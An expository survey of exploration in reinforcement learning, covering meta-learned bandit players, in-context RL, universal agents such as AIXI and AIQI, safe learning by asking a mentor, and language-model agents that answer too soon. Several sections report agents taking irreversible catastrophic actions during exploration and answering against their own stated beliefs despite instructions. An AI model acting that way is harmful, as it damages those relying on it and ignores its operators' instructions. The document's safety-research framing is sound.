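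RL² also failed in a bandit with an oracle. One of ten arms pays 5 and the rest pay 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm pays 5. Pulling the oracle earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for one of the other ten arms chosen at random, but afterwards the player can collect 5 every time. RL² learned to pull the oracle first but did not consistently use the information it revealed.

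Kuo and colleagues solved both tasks by adding a second training signal. The recurrent part of the network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the part that chooses actions learned from reward. The resulting memory was also closer to the Bayesian belief. The policy still learned by a model-free method, but the network learned a model of the environment by learning to predict it, so the success on these hardest tasks was not purely model-free.

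Training can also stall before the network learns to use the result of its first pull. In the two-pull problem, an untrained network makes its second choice at random, so games average 1.025 if they begin with the new machine and 1.075 if they begin with the known one. Policy gradient therefore makes the network less likely to try the new machine first. Trying it first beats pulling the known machine twice only if the network uses the result correctly at least 95% of the time, and the network can learn to do so only in games that begin with the new machine.

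*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) identifies this trap and shows that it can greatly reduce reward. In the paper's bandit, one arm always pays 0.5 and the others pay 0 on average, though some pay much more. Four of five RL² runs learned to pull only the sure arm and earned exactly 50 in 100 pulls. When Norman and Clune lowered the sure arm's payout to 0, RL² learned to explore and did well.

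They found the same pattern in a dark grid with hidden rewards, two thirds of them negative, and in a maze where each visible prize is a trap 70% of the time:

| Method | Bandit with a sure arm | Dark grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD (learns a belief about the task) | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX (adds a fading bonus for novelty) | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
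| Posterior sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
| Random choices | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot in the maze, which avoids every trap and every prize. Longer training did not help.

First-Explore trains two policies. One tries to maximise its reward in the next episode, given what the agent has seen. The other explores, and is trained on how well the first policy then does. Training therefore no longer pushes the agent from exploring towards a safe option because it uses information poorly early on. Once both policies are trained, a search finds how many episodes the agent should explore before switching permanently to the first policy.

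The method avoids the trap but does not solve the Bayesian problem. The exploring policy looks only one episode ahead, and Norman and Clune point out that a series of explorations chosen this way need not be the best series. The policy also ignores its own losses. In their example, a kitchen robot tries out dangerous mistakes because the penalties don't affect it. In the tiger game, such a policy would tend to open a door, since that reveals the tiger's position in a single step.

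### A prior the network cannot revise

A network that avoids this failure is still limited by its training distribution. Mikulik and colleagues trained some of their coin predictors on coins with evenly spread probabilities of heads and others on coins with mostly low ones. After one head, the first group should predict another with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 2/7, and each prediction is correct for the prior that group was trained on.

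An agent with such a prior may never see the evidence that would correct it. Suppose a network trains on the lunch problem in many towns where one new café in twenty is excellent. That is below the threshold of one in eleven, so it learns to always eat in the canteen. In a town where one café in five is excellent, it would still never try a café, so it would earn 60 instead of 64.8 and get no evidence of its mistake.

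The designer may not have chosen the prior. Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, must repeatedly return to some memory state. The stretches between returns act like separate training tasks, so the network can pick up a learning strategy that nobody planned. Ortega and colleagues list this as an open problem in AI safety because it is hard to control what the network learns this way.

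### Is this a counterexample?

Policy gradient does not estimate how a slot machine works, but in the simpler tasks it learns to play close to Bayes-optimally. Model-free learning can therefore account for the value of information. This result does not refute the narrower claim that learners whose values depend only on the current state cannot do so. A recurrent network's choices depend on the history, so when exploring leads to better choices later, the extra reward reinforces exploring during training.

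Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this with a value learner. They used DQN, the method that kept repeating its wrong guess about a clothing photograph, to train a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate action values from its recent history. At test time it received no bonus for exploring. The same three-armed bandit, or the same grid with holes in the ice, came back for 30 episodes on average before a new one replaced it. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means play with full knowledge:

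| Memory (tokens) | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | – |

Posterior sampling scored 0.61 on the bandit. Exploration also disappeared when every episode was a new task, since nothing learned in one episode could help in the next.

The grid gives better evidence than the bandit that the agent learned the value of information. On the bandit, the agent explored almost as well when training ignored all reward from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to erratic choices that happen to resemble posterior sampling. On the grid, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

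These results do not settle the matter in favour of model-free learning. Memory alone is not enough, since recurrent PPO did worse than BootDQN in the search-and-rescue grid. The training process is also not Bayes-optimal, even when the trained network is. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit players trained for 100 million steps, and the reward lost during training was not counted. Training also relies on undirected exploration, which fails in a long corridor because a new network would almost never make a successful trip to learn from.

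### Larger agents

Since 2023, researchers have scaled this idea up under the name in-context reinforcement learning. The agent's weights stay fixed on a new task, and it improves by taking the record of its own attempts as input. How it learns to explore depends on what it was trained to do.

Some of these agents copy experts. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, from controlling robot hands to heating buildings. The model learned to use a sample of experience from a task to predict what an expert would do in each situation. On 46 new tasks, it did about as well without starting demonstrations as with them in eight of ten domains, but did worse without them in the two hardest groups of robot tasks.

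Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model's exploration remains limited. The training signal, which they describe as a form of posterior sampling, may be part of the reason. An expert who already knows the task never acts just to identify it, so the model has no such behaviour to copy.

Another method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a model to copy the whole learning history of a reinforcement learning algorithm, including its early mistakes. The model learns how to improve, but it explores the way the copied algorithm does. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) repeatedly compresses these long histories into a memory of fixed size. This generally matched or beat the original method with much shorter inputs, which fits the observation that a few counts can replace a long record of pulls.

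Agents trained on reward have a direct reason to explore, but they can still fail in the way Norman and Clune describe. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) learned to adapt to unfamiliar tasks in simulated worlds about as quickly as people do. Its developers noted that it always maximized the return of the current episode rather than the total over all episodes. Norman and Clune suspect that it would struggle on tasks where the first attempts must lose reward.

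In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three attempts at each task, kept the record of earlier attempts in its input, and rewarded it for its total number of successes. A failed first attempt that reveals part of a maze can therefore increase the total reward by helping the model succeed on the next two. They trained on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and tested on two others, Maze and Mastermind. A model with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, a much larger commercial model, and clearly beat models trained with standard reinforcement learning.

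The Bayesian argument does not apply to this success, because neither test game came from the training distribution. The model must have carried over something more general about using early attempts to inform later ones. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because the full record had to fit into 32,768 tokens. With more attempts, the information from a failed first try could help in more of the later ones.

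## A universal agent that learns values without a model

A recurrent network trained on many slot machines gets its prior from the choice of those machines. Researchers on universal agents study a harder case, in which the agent has only one lifetime and the environment could be anything a computer can simulate. Until 2026, every agent proven optimal in this setting was model-based.

### AIXI

The standard universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment, written ν, is any computable rule that turns the whole history and the latest action into probabilities for the next observation and reward. An environment may change its behavior after a million steps, and it may contain traps.

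AIXI gives every such environment a prior weight w(ν). The usual choice is Solomonoff's universal prior, under which, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, the weight falls exponentially with the environment's complexity. If the shortest program for one environment is ten bits longer than the shortest program for another, its weight is about a thousand times smaller. AIXI averages all the environments into one mixture:

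ξ = Σ w(ν) ν, summed over ν

AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q-value in ξ. These Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation over histories with an extremely wide prior, so AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. No program can compute it exactly, so *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) uses a smaller class of models instead of the full mixture, and simulated play instead of exact planning.

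*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies in that class.

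Which policy is Bayes-optimal depends heavily on the prior. For any computable policy, Leike constructs a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a chosen threshold. The prior puts most of its weight on environments that give zero reward forever once the agent departs from the policy. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this belief, like the network that learned to expect bad cafés and never tried one.

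### Predicting its own returns

In February 2026, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, presented the first model-free agent with an optimality proof in this setting. They call it AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction. It estimates the return

R = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …)

where the factor 1 − γ keeps the return between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It looks back at earlier steps and works out the return that followed each of them, counting only the next H rewards and rounding down to a multiple of 1/M.
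2. It inserts these returns into its history. A return is complete only after H rewards have arrived, so the agent does this only at every Nth step, with N at least H.
3. For each action, a Bayesian mixture of return predictors reads this history and gives a probability for every possible return. A predictor has more weight if it predicted earlier returns well.
4. The agent takes the average of the predicted returns as its Q-value for the action.
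5. It chooses its action by epsilon-greedy exploration, with τ as the probability of a random choice.

AIQI learns Q-values that depend on the whole history, without predicting observations or planning. It learns them from the returns that followed its actions, whereas Q-learning and BEN use targets that include their own estimates.

These returns can include the value of information. If the agent goes back to good cafés and avoids bad ones, the returns that follow its first visits reflect this habit. But it visits each café for the first time only once. To value that visit correctly in advance, it must either generalize from its first visits to other cafés or happen to start with suitable weights on its predictors.

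### A predictor that has to include its own agent

A Bayesian mixture learns to predict well if one of its members is correct and starts with a positive weight. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet here because AIQI's return depends on its later actions, which depend on the mixture. One member of the mixture therefore has to correctly describe an agent that the whole mixture controls.

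Even a class that includes every computable predictor may lack the correct one. This is because no program can compute the mixture of all of them, so AIQI's own behaviour is not computable either.

The known solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that use the oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own next output and then outputs the opposite, any definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle can stay consistent by answering at random. If the class contains every predictor that a program with access to the oracle can express, and the environment is of the same kind, then AIQI's own returns fall inside the class. AIQI also has to break ties between actions at random.

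Leike constructs a class of this kind that is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it increasingly well, but without a known bound on the remaining error. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to mixtures over whole universes that can also query an oracle, and proves that the predictions converge to the correct ones. So the assumption is consistent, but a practical learner is unlikely to satisfy it exactly.

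### What the theorems promise

Kim and Lee's main result, Theorem 4.6, says that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. For every environment in the class, with probability 1,

limsup [ V*(h) − V^π(h) ] ≤ ε

as the history h grows. V*(h) is the best return that any policy could get from h onwards, and V^π(h) is the return that the agent's own policy gets from there. The theorem requires a grain of truth for every environment in the class, and it restricts the agent's settings:

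- The exploration rate τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10.
- M is at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)).
- H is so long that the rewards after it add at most ε(1 − γ)/10 to the return.
- N is at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, τ can be at most 0.001, M must be at least 1,000, H is 66 and N must be at least 104. The agent then needs at least 104 mixtures, one for each position in the cycle.

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth along the agent's own history. Random exploration gives every short sequence of actions a positive probability, so the predictions also become accurate for sequences the agent would normally avoid. The agent therefore eventually chooses an action that is nearly best given how it will act later. If this also holds in every situation it could reach over the next N − H steps, even a longer plan cannot do much better. The proof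 limits each of five sources of error to ε/5.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and a rate derived from its proof would be very slow. With the settings above and two actions, the proof's guarantee starts only once the prediction error is below about 10⁻¹²⁹. AIQI may do well much sooner.

Theorem 4.8 shows that AIQI is also asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal: its expected return in the mixture ξ eventually comes within ε of AIXI's best possible return from the same history. This follows from the upper bound that averages the values of the known environments, because an agent that is nearly optimal in each environment that remains plausible is nearly optimal on average over them.

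The result holds for every prior over the class at once. Except in simple problems, no policy can be Bayes-optimal from the first step under every prior, because the best first action depends on the prior. The theorem applies only after the evidence, or the agent's own earlier actions, have made the differences between priors unimportant.

Kim and Lee extend the main theorem to several agents. If each is an AIQI agent with a grain of truth about the others, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

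### Learning from someone else's record

AIQI learns the value of actions for the policy that produced its history, so a history from a different policy can mislead it. An agent is self-optimizing if it would act optimally after taking over from another policy with a long enough history. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is. Theorem 4.10 shows that AIQI need not be self-optimizing in such cases, even approximately.

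The counterexample is a game with short rounds. In a version with two moves per round, playing A twice gives a reward of 1, opening with A and then playing anything else gives 0, and any other opening gives 0.3. Suppose the earlier player often opened with A but followed it with a second A only 15% of the time. Rounds that opened with A then gave an average reward of 0.15, which is less than 0.3, so AIQI avoids A when it takes over. The best policy always plays A and gets 1 per round. A model-based agent could learn from the few rounds with two As that this sequence gives 1, whoever played it.

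The same mistake can happen in the lunch problem if the record comes from a colleague who tries every new café once and then always goes back to the canteen. That habit makes a first visit look worse than never going.

### Self-AIXI

Kim and Lee also apply their proof to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. This agent learns a model of the environment and a model of its own behaviour. It calculates each action's value from the interaction of the two models, then takes the action with the highest value. Self-AIXI is model-based, although it does not search for the best plan.

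The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal assumes that the agent's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but does not construct a class for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out this gap and uses reflective oracles to construct such a class. This leaves a second assumption, which Catt and colleagues called off-policy sensibility. Kim and Lee remove it by adding random exploration with probability τ. Their version is asymptotically ε-optimal, with ε depending on τ, but its policy class must still contain a grain of truth.

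### Three small games

Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI whose predictors are variable-length Markov models. They compared it with the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, which uses the same kind of model to predict observations and then plans by simulation. They ran both with eight random seeds on three games: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock again after winning with it, a simplified poker with three cards, and a 4 by 4 grid with a goal.

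For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three games, largely because it does not plan before every action. The comparison is less informative about learning from few steps, because AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation for 10,000. To save time, Kim and Lee also reduced the AIXI approximation's simulations in the grid from the default to 40 per decision, and they note that it can reach optimal play with far more computation.

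The experiments don't test the theorems. They set N equal to H, without the extra steps that the proof requires, and set M to 9 or 13. Mistakes in these games also have no permanent consequences.

### A button that cannot be pressed twice

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 on every step. The other presses a button that ends all further choice, after which the reward is 1 forever with probability 0.1 and 0 forever otherwise. The agent knows these probabilities.

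Pressing the button has an expected return of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for never pressing it, so the Bayes-optimal agent never presses it. Information has no value here because the agent cannot use what it learns.

An agent with τ = 0.01 that otherwise takes the safe action presses the button by accident with probability 0.005 per step. The probability that it has pressed the button within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, Theorem 4.6 requires a τ of at most 0.001. Lowering τ to 0.001 only delays the accident, since the agent reaches the same probability after 10,000 steps.

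The optimality gap V*(h) − V^π(h) compares the agent only with policies that start from the same history, so it doesn't reflect the disaster. Once the button has given a reward of 0, every policy gets 0 from then on, and the gap is zero.

| Agent | Pressed within 1,000 steps | Long-run average reward | Final gap if the button is good | Final gap if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
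| Random exploration, τ = 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling, new draw every 10 steps | Over 99.9% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayes-optimal agent is the only one of the three that is not asymptotically optimal, because it never finds out when the button is good. The other two agents earn a fifth as much as it does in the long run.

This holds however the agent explores. If the button is good, an agent that might never press it has a positive probability of a permanent gap of 0.5, so any agent with a guaranteed ε below 0.5 must eventually press it. Before pressing, the agent can't tell a good button from a bad one, so it will also press a bad one.

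In AIQI's defence, the limit on τ depends on γ and keeps accidents rare within the period that matters under the agent's discounting. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, the expected discounted return at the first step is 0.498, against 0.5 for the Bayes-optimal agent. The loss is small because the press usually comes after discounting has made rewards negligible. The press would still matter to someone who depends on the agent at step 10,000.

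Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the strong and weak versions of asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They write that an agent would count as optimal by this standard even if it deliberately entered a "hell" state with no way out, and they consider this unavoidable for learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

### Why AIXI fails the same standard

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, which requires only that the gap between its value and the best possible value vanishes on average over time. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. In Leike's version of the result, AIXI's value ends up permanently 0.5 below the best possible value in some environment.

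Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else pays 0 forever. The prior probability that it never pays is 1/2, and the probability that it pays from the very first step is 1/4. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start and then going back to action 0 if it fails is worth

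0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

in normalized returns, against 0.5 for never trying it. So the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on. But suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is then only 1/103, and one more try is worth at most 0.455. The agent never tries it again. If action 1 starts paying at step 200, the agent earns 0.5 per step forever when it could have had 1.

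Lattimore and Hutter prove more broadly that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically optimal. In an environment where "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0, a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". But another environment can look the same up to that point, except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 on every later "down". The policy never discovers this reward, so its value stays at least 0.25 below the optimum.

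Leike stresses that this holds only for deterministic policies. With γ = 0.9, three "downs" in a row are enough to unlock the reward. An agent that explores at random with τ = 0.001 does this by chance about once in eight billion steps, so it eventually finds the reward. AIQI explores at random, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Other randomized agents do too. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, a model-based agent whose probability of exploring depends on how much information it expects to gain. Its gap from the optimal value shrinks to zero if its horizon is bounded. AIQI explores at a constant rate, so it can only get within ε of optimal.

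### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the button. Their Theorem 1 covers strongly asymptotically optimal agents in environments where an agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever. For any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot do even this has lost much of its power to act.

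The proof has two steps:

- Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only finitely often. In some computable environment that matches everything it has seen, one more try would bring the maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this, so it tries every sequence infinitely often.
- If one of those sequences destroys the agent with a probability of at least, say, 1% whenever it tries it, the probability of surviving n tries is at most 0.99ⁿ, which goes to zero.

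The theorem does not directly cover an agent that only gets within ε, but its second step applies to AIQI. With two actions, AIQI always has at least a (τ/2)^k probability of carrying out any given sequence of k actions, so it too tries every sequence infinitely often if it has unlimited opportunities.

Theorem 2 gives a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, such as one that uses posterior sampling. Given these results, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges that exploring is not worth the risk.

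One response is to assume that every mistake can be undone, as most theory of reinforcement learning does. Leike proves that posterior sampling has low regret in general environments under an assumption of this kind. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms built on the assumption may fail badly in dangerous environments, where some mistakes cannot be undone.

### Asking instead of trying

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It lets the mentor choose the action with a probability that depends on the expected information gain, and otherwise maximizes expected return under its full Bayesian belief. They prove that if the agent's horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's true policy, Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to zero. In a simple environment with a trap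 and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

If the mentor never presses the button, Mentee explores without pressing it. If the button is good, Mentee may never find out, like the Bayes-optimal agent. The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. The mentor has to avoid danger in practice but does not have to recognize it when asked.

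Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that this guarantee is still too weak because it measures performance from whatever situation the agent has reached. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path, so an agent that presses a bad button loses 0.5 relative to the mentor on every later step. In their example of why learning is difficult, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee high reward.

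When their agent meets a situation unlike those it has seen, it asks the mentor what to do. They prove that both its total shortfall and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, even with infinitely many states. The agent must be able to transfer what it learned from one state to similar ones.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of features describing a state grows. With n features, the shortfall grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per step after a million steps is about 0.03 with one feature and about 0.53 with ten.

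An agent's average risk per step can shrink to zero even when a disaster is almost certain over the whole run. Suppose an agent explores at random with probability 1/t at step t. Its chance of pressing the button on any one step goes to zero, but after a million steps it has pressed the button with probability 99.9%. For this reason, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) bounds the total probability of catastrophe over the whole run, which goes to zero as the run gets longer. However, the paper does not consider reward.

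A mentor can also help an agent do better than the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy for problems with finitely many states and hypotheses. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can approach the best possible reward. A good button would therefore be worth pressing if the mentor, who knows it is good, sometimes presses it.

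If the agent has no one to ask, it can only hold back. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can act or abstain on each input, where a wrong action can do unlimited damage. The proposed algorithm tries an action only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, roughly on inputs close to familiar ones. Its average shortfall goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can achieve this, because there is no safe way to find out where acting is better than abstaining. The button is such a case, because the agent can't try a smaller press to find out whether the button is good.

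## Language-model agents that answer too soon

Unlike the agent with the button, agents built on language models often have a safe way to learn more before they act, but they stop before using it. In a loop, the model reads its task and the record so far, writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a move, and receives the result. The episode ends when it gives its answer. Many of these agents answer while the evidence still allows several answers, sometimes just after writing that it does.

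Sin, Feng and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University studied this fault in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), using games in which a computer can calculate exactly what the agent should believe at every step. In November 2026 they published reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), a training method that uses this calculation.

### Two cups left

In one example, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. On each turn, the agent can lift one cup or name a cup, which ends the game. It has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, so the red cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4 with equal probability. If the agent names one of these cups now, it will be right half of the time. If it lifts cup 2 first, it will either see the red cylinder or know that the cylinder is under cup 4, so its answer will be right.

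Training usually rewards only the final answer. For the standard methods in their comparison, Sin and colleagues gave a reward of nearly 1 for a correct answer, reduced by 0.1% for each step taken, and 0 for a wrong one. Naming a cup now therefore has an expected reward of about 0.5, while lifting one more cup first has an expected reward of about 1, so the Bayes-optimal policy lifts the cup.

A single episode does not show this. If the agent names cup 4 and happens to be right, it earns 0.1% more than if it had checked first, because it answers one step sooner.

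GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, samples a group of episodes from the same starting state. It makes every action in an above-average episode more likely and every action in a below-average one less likely. Suppose the agent lifts cups 1 and 3 in each of two episodes, then names cup 4 in one and cup 2 in the other. If one episode scores above average and the other below, the same two lifts become more likely because of one episode and less likely because of the other.

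### Scoring an action against the evidence

A simulator for the cups game contains every possible arrangement and what each action would reveal, so it can compute the exact posterior after each step. RLVB uses this posterior to run a teacher, a policy that looks ahead over the ways the belief could change. If the agent always names the most likely answer, the teacher's values are

Q(b, y) = log [ c(t) b(y) ] for giving the answer y

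Q(b, a) = Σ p(o | b, a) V(b_o), summed over observations o, for an action a that gathers evidence

Here b(y) is the posterior probability that y is correct, c(t) is a discount that falls by 2% per step in the cups game, and V(b_o) is the highest value available after observation o.

Leaving out the discount for the steps already taken, naming cup 4 is worth log 0.5 = −0.693, and lifting a cup is worth log 0.98 = −0.020. The teacher usually takes the better option, but it answers with probability

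1 / (1 + exp(0.673 / 0.1)) = 0.0012

where 0.1 is a temperature that sets how strictly it follows the values. It divides this probability equally between cups 2 and 4. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of taking it, which is −7.42 for naming cup 4 and almost 0 for lifting either remaining cup. Naming cup 4 scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there.

Unlike an expert who could see the cylinder, the RLVB teacher has only the evidence that the agent has, so it lifts cups.

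At each point in a game, the agent writes many alternative turns, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RLVB therefore compares actions taken on the same evidence. The training depends on a model of the environment that the designers supply, and the agent does not learn one itself.

The teacher is not exactly Bayes-optimal for the outcome reward, because it maximizes the average log probability of being right. Suppose an agent can either answer now, with a 40% chance of being right, or try a move that reveals the answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses the game. Ignoring the discount, the move has the higher expected reward. But the teacher scores a lost game as if the agent knew nothing, which is log(1/16) when there are 16 possible targets. The move therefore scores 0.4 × log(1/16) = −1.11, while answering scores log 0.4 = −0.92, so the teacher answers.

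### Three small models on three benchmarks

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, which read images as well as text: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training used only the first of three benchmarks:

- HiddenGames has seven tasks, including the cups game, Minesweeper and a search for a key in a grid of rooms. The test used 756 games with new maps, colours and starting positions.
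- Pro-Worlds has 15 games in which the agent sees a large picture one small tile at a time. It can move at most 35 times before it chooses among eight or ten answers.
- RoboQuest has ten kitchen tasks, such as finding the parcel with an unusual weight. Here the agents chose actions in text, and scripts carried them out. The simulator cannot compute an exact posterior for these tasks.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended correctly, averaged over the three models.

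| Method | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 | – |
| Untrained, but writes down its belief | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 | +3.8 |
| GRPO, reward for the final answer | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 | −1.0 |
| PPO, reward for the final answer | 24.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 | −5.1 |
| PPO, with a judge scoring each belief | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 | +7.9 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 | +17.1 |
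| RLVB's teacher | 97.5 | 100 | – | – |

RLVB improved every model on every benchmark. Repeated training runs of one model differed by up to 4 points, far less than the average gain.

The judge in the fifth row is another language model that is given the true answer. In the cups game, it can give a low score to the correct belief "cups 2 or 4" and reward "cup 4" when that happens to be right. RLVB did better than the method that uses this judge in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

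### Answering against a stated belief

Before each action, the agents wrote a line listing the answers they still considered possible. Sin and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer had a posterior probability of at least 95%. They looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several answers. Before RLVB training, the models answered on 3 to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and benchmark, although they had been instructed to wait until the evidence identified the answer. After training, they answered on 0.1 to 2.2%.

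On HiddenGames, the untrained models gave 64–97% of their answers too early. Across all three benchmarks, the share of premature answers fell from 76–87% without training to 44–46% with RLVB.

The trained agents were more accurate because they answered later. On the five HiddenGames tasks that end with an answer, accuracy rose by 18.1 points. Having more evidence raised it by 26.7 points, but the trained agents answered less accurately at the same level of evidence, which lowered it by 8.5. Their written beliefs were not consistently more accurate than before training, and their individual steps revealed about as much as the untrained agents' steps.

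The trained agents also did not learn where to look. On Pro-Worlds, the teacher needs 14.7 moves on average, while the trained agents made about 30 and still had sufficient evidence in only 12% of episodes. The reward does little to encourage better moves, since a useless lift or step scores only about 0.2 below the best action, while a guess between two cups scores about 7.4 below. In Minesweeper, RLVB agents often never answered, and won 0.2% of games, compared with 1.3% for the untrained models.

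The published account is inconsistent about the penalty for extra steps once the answer is certain. The main text describes a small penalty, but the appendix sets the teacher's probability of answering to 1, which would make the penalty for any further step extremely large. The trained agents often check an answer they have already found, which fits the small penalty.

Rewarding only the written beliefs did not help. Qwen3-VL-4B trained this way scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, 14.6% on Pro-Worlds and 19.7% on RoboQuest, compared with 24.5%, 18.2% and 34.0% for the untrained model, which also wrote down its beliefs. Adding a belief reward to the action reward left the HiddenGames score almost unchanged and lowered the RoboQuest score from 55.5% to 45.8%. On HiddenGames turns where the agent trained with both rewards listed a single answer, it gave that answer 98% of the time when the evidence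 allowed only that one, and 95% of the time when the evidence still allowed others.

### Why the outcome reward did not teach waiting

Unlike the agent that kept repeating a wrong clothing label, which could not see its earlier guesses, language-model agents receive every past action and observation. Their policies can therefore depend on all the evidence. RLVB taught the same networks to wait before answering, and the best policy under the outcome reward also waits. The agents therefore answer too soon mainly because of how training assigns credit to individual actions, not because of limits on what their policies can express.

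In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) formalize the credit problem. They prove that an estimate of an action's worth based only on the episode's total reward has an unavoidable error whenever decisions of different worth can lead to the same total. In the cups game, a reward of nearly 1 can follow a guess worth 0.5 or a lift worth 1.

This theorem concerns the error on single decisions. It does not show that training on outcomes must fail, because lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over many episodes. The recurrent networks trained on slot machines learned to explore from reward alone, but they trained for 100 million steps. Here GRPO had 50 updates with 32 episodes each, or 1,600 episodes in all. After training, 18.8 to 53.1% of its groups gave no signal because every episode in the group received the same reward.

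Misreading the images weakened the signal further. On the table-top tasks, the two Qwen3-VL models trained with RLVB were right on only 55.6% and 52.3% of the answers they gave with sufficient evidence. If an agent is right 55% of the time after seeing the decisive cup, lifting it raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points over guessing. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 800 episodes with the lift and 800 without. An agent that always reads the cup correctly gains 50 points, which takes only about four episodes of each kind to detect.

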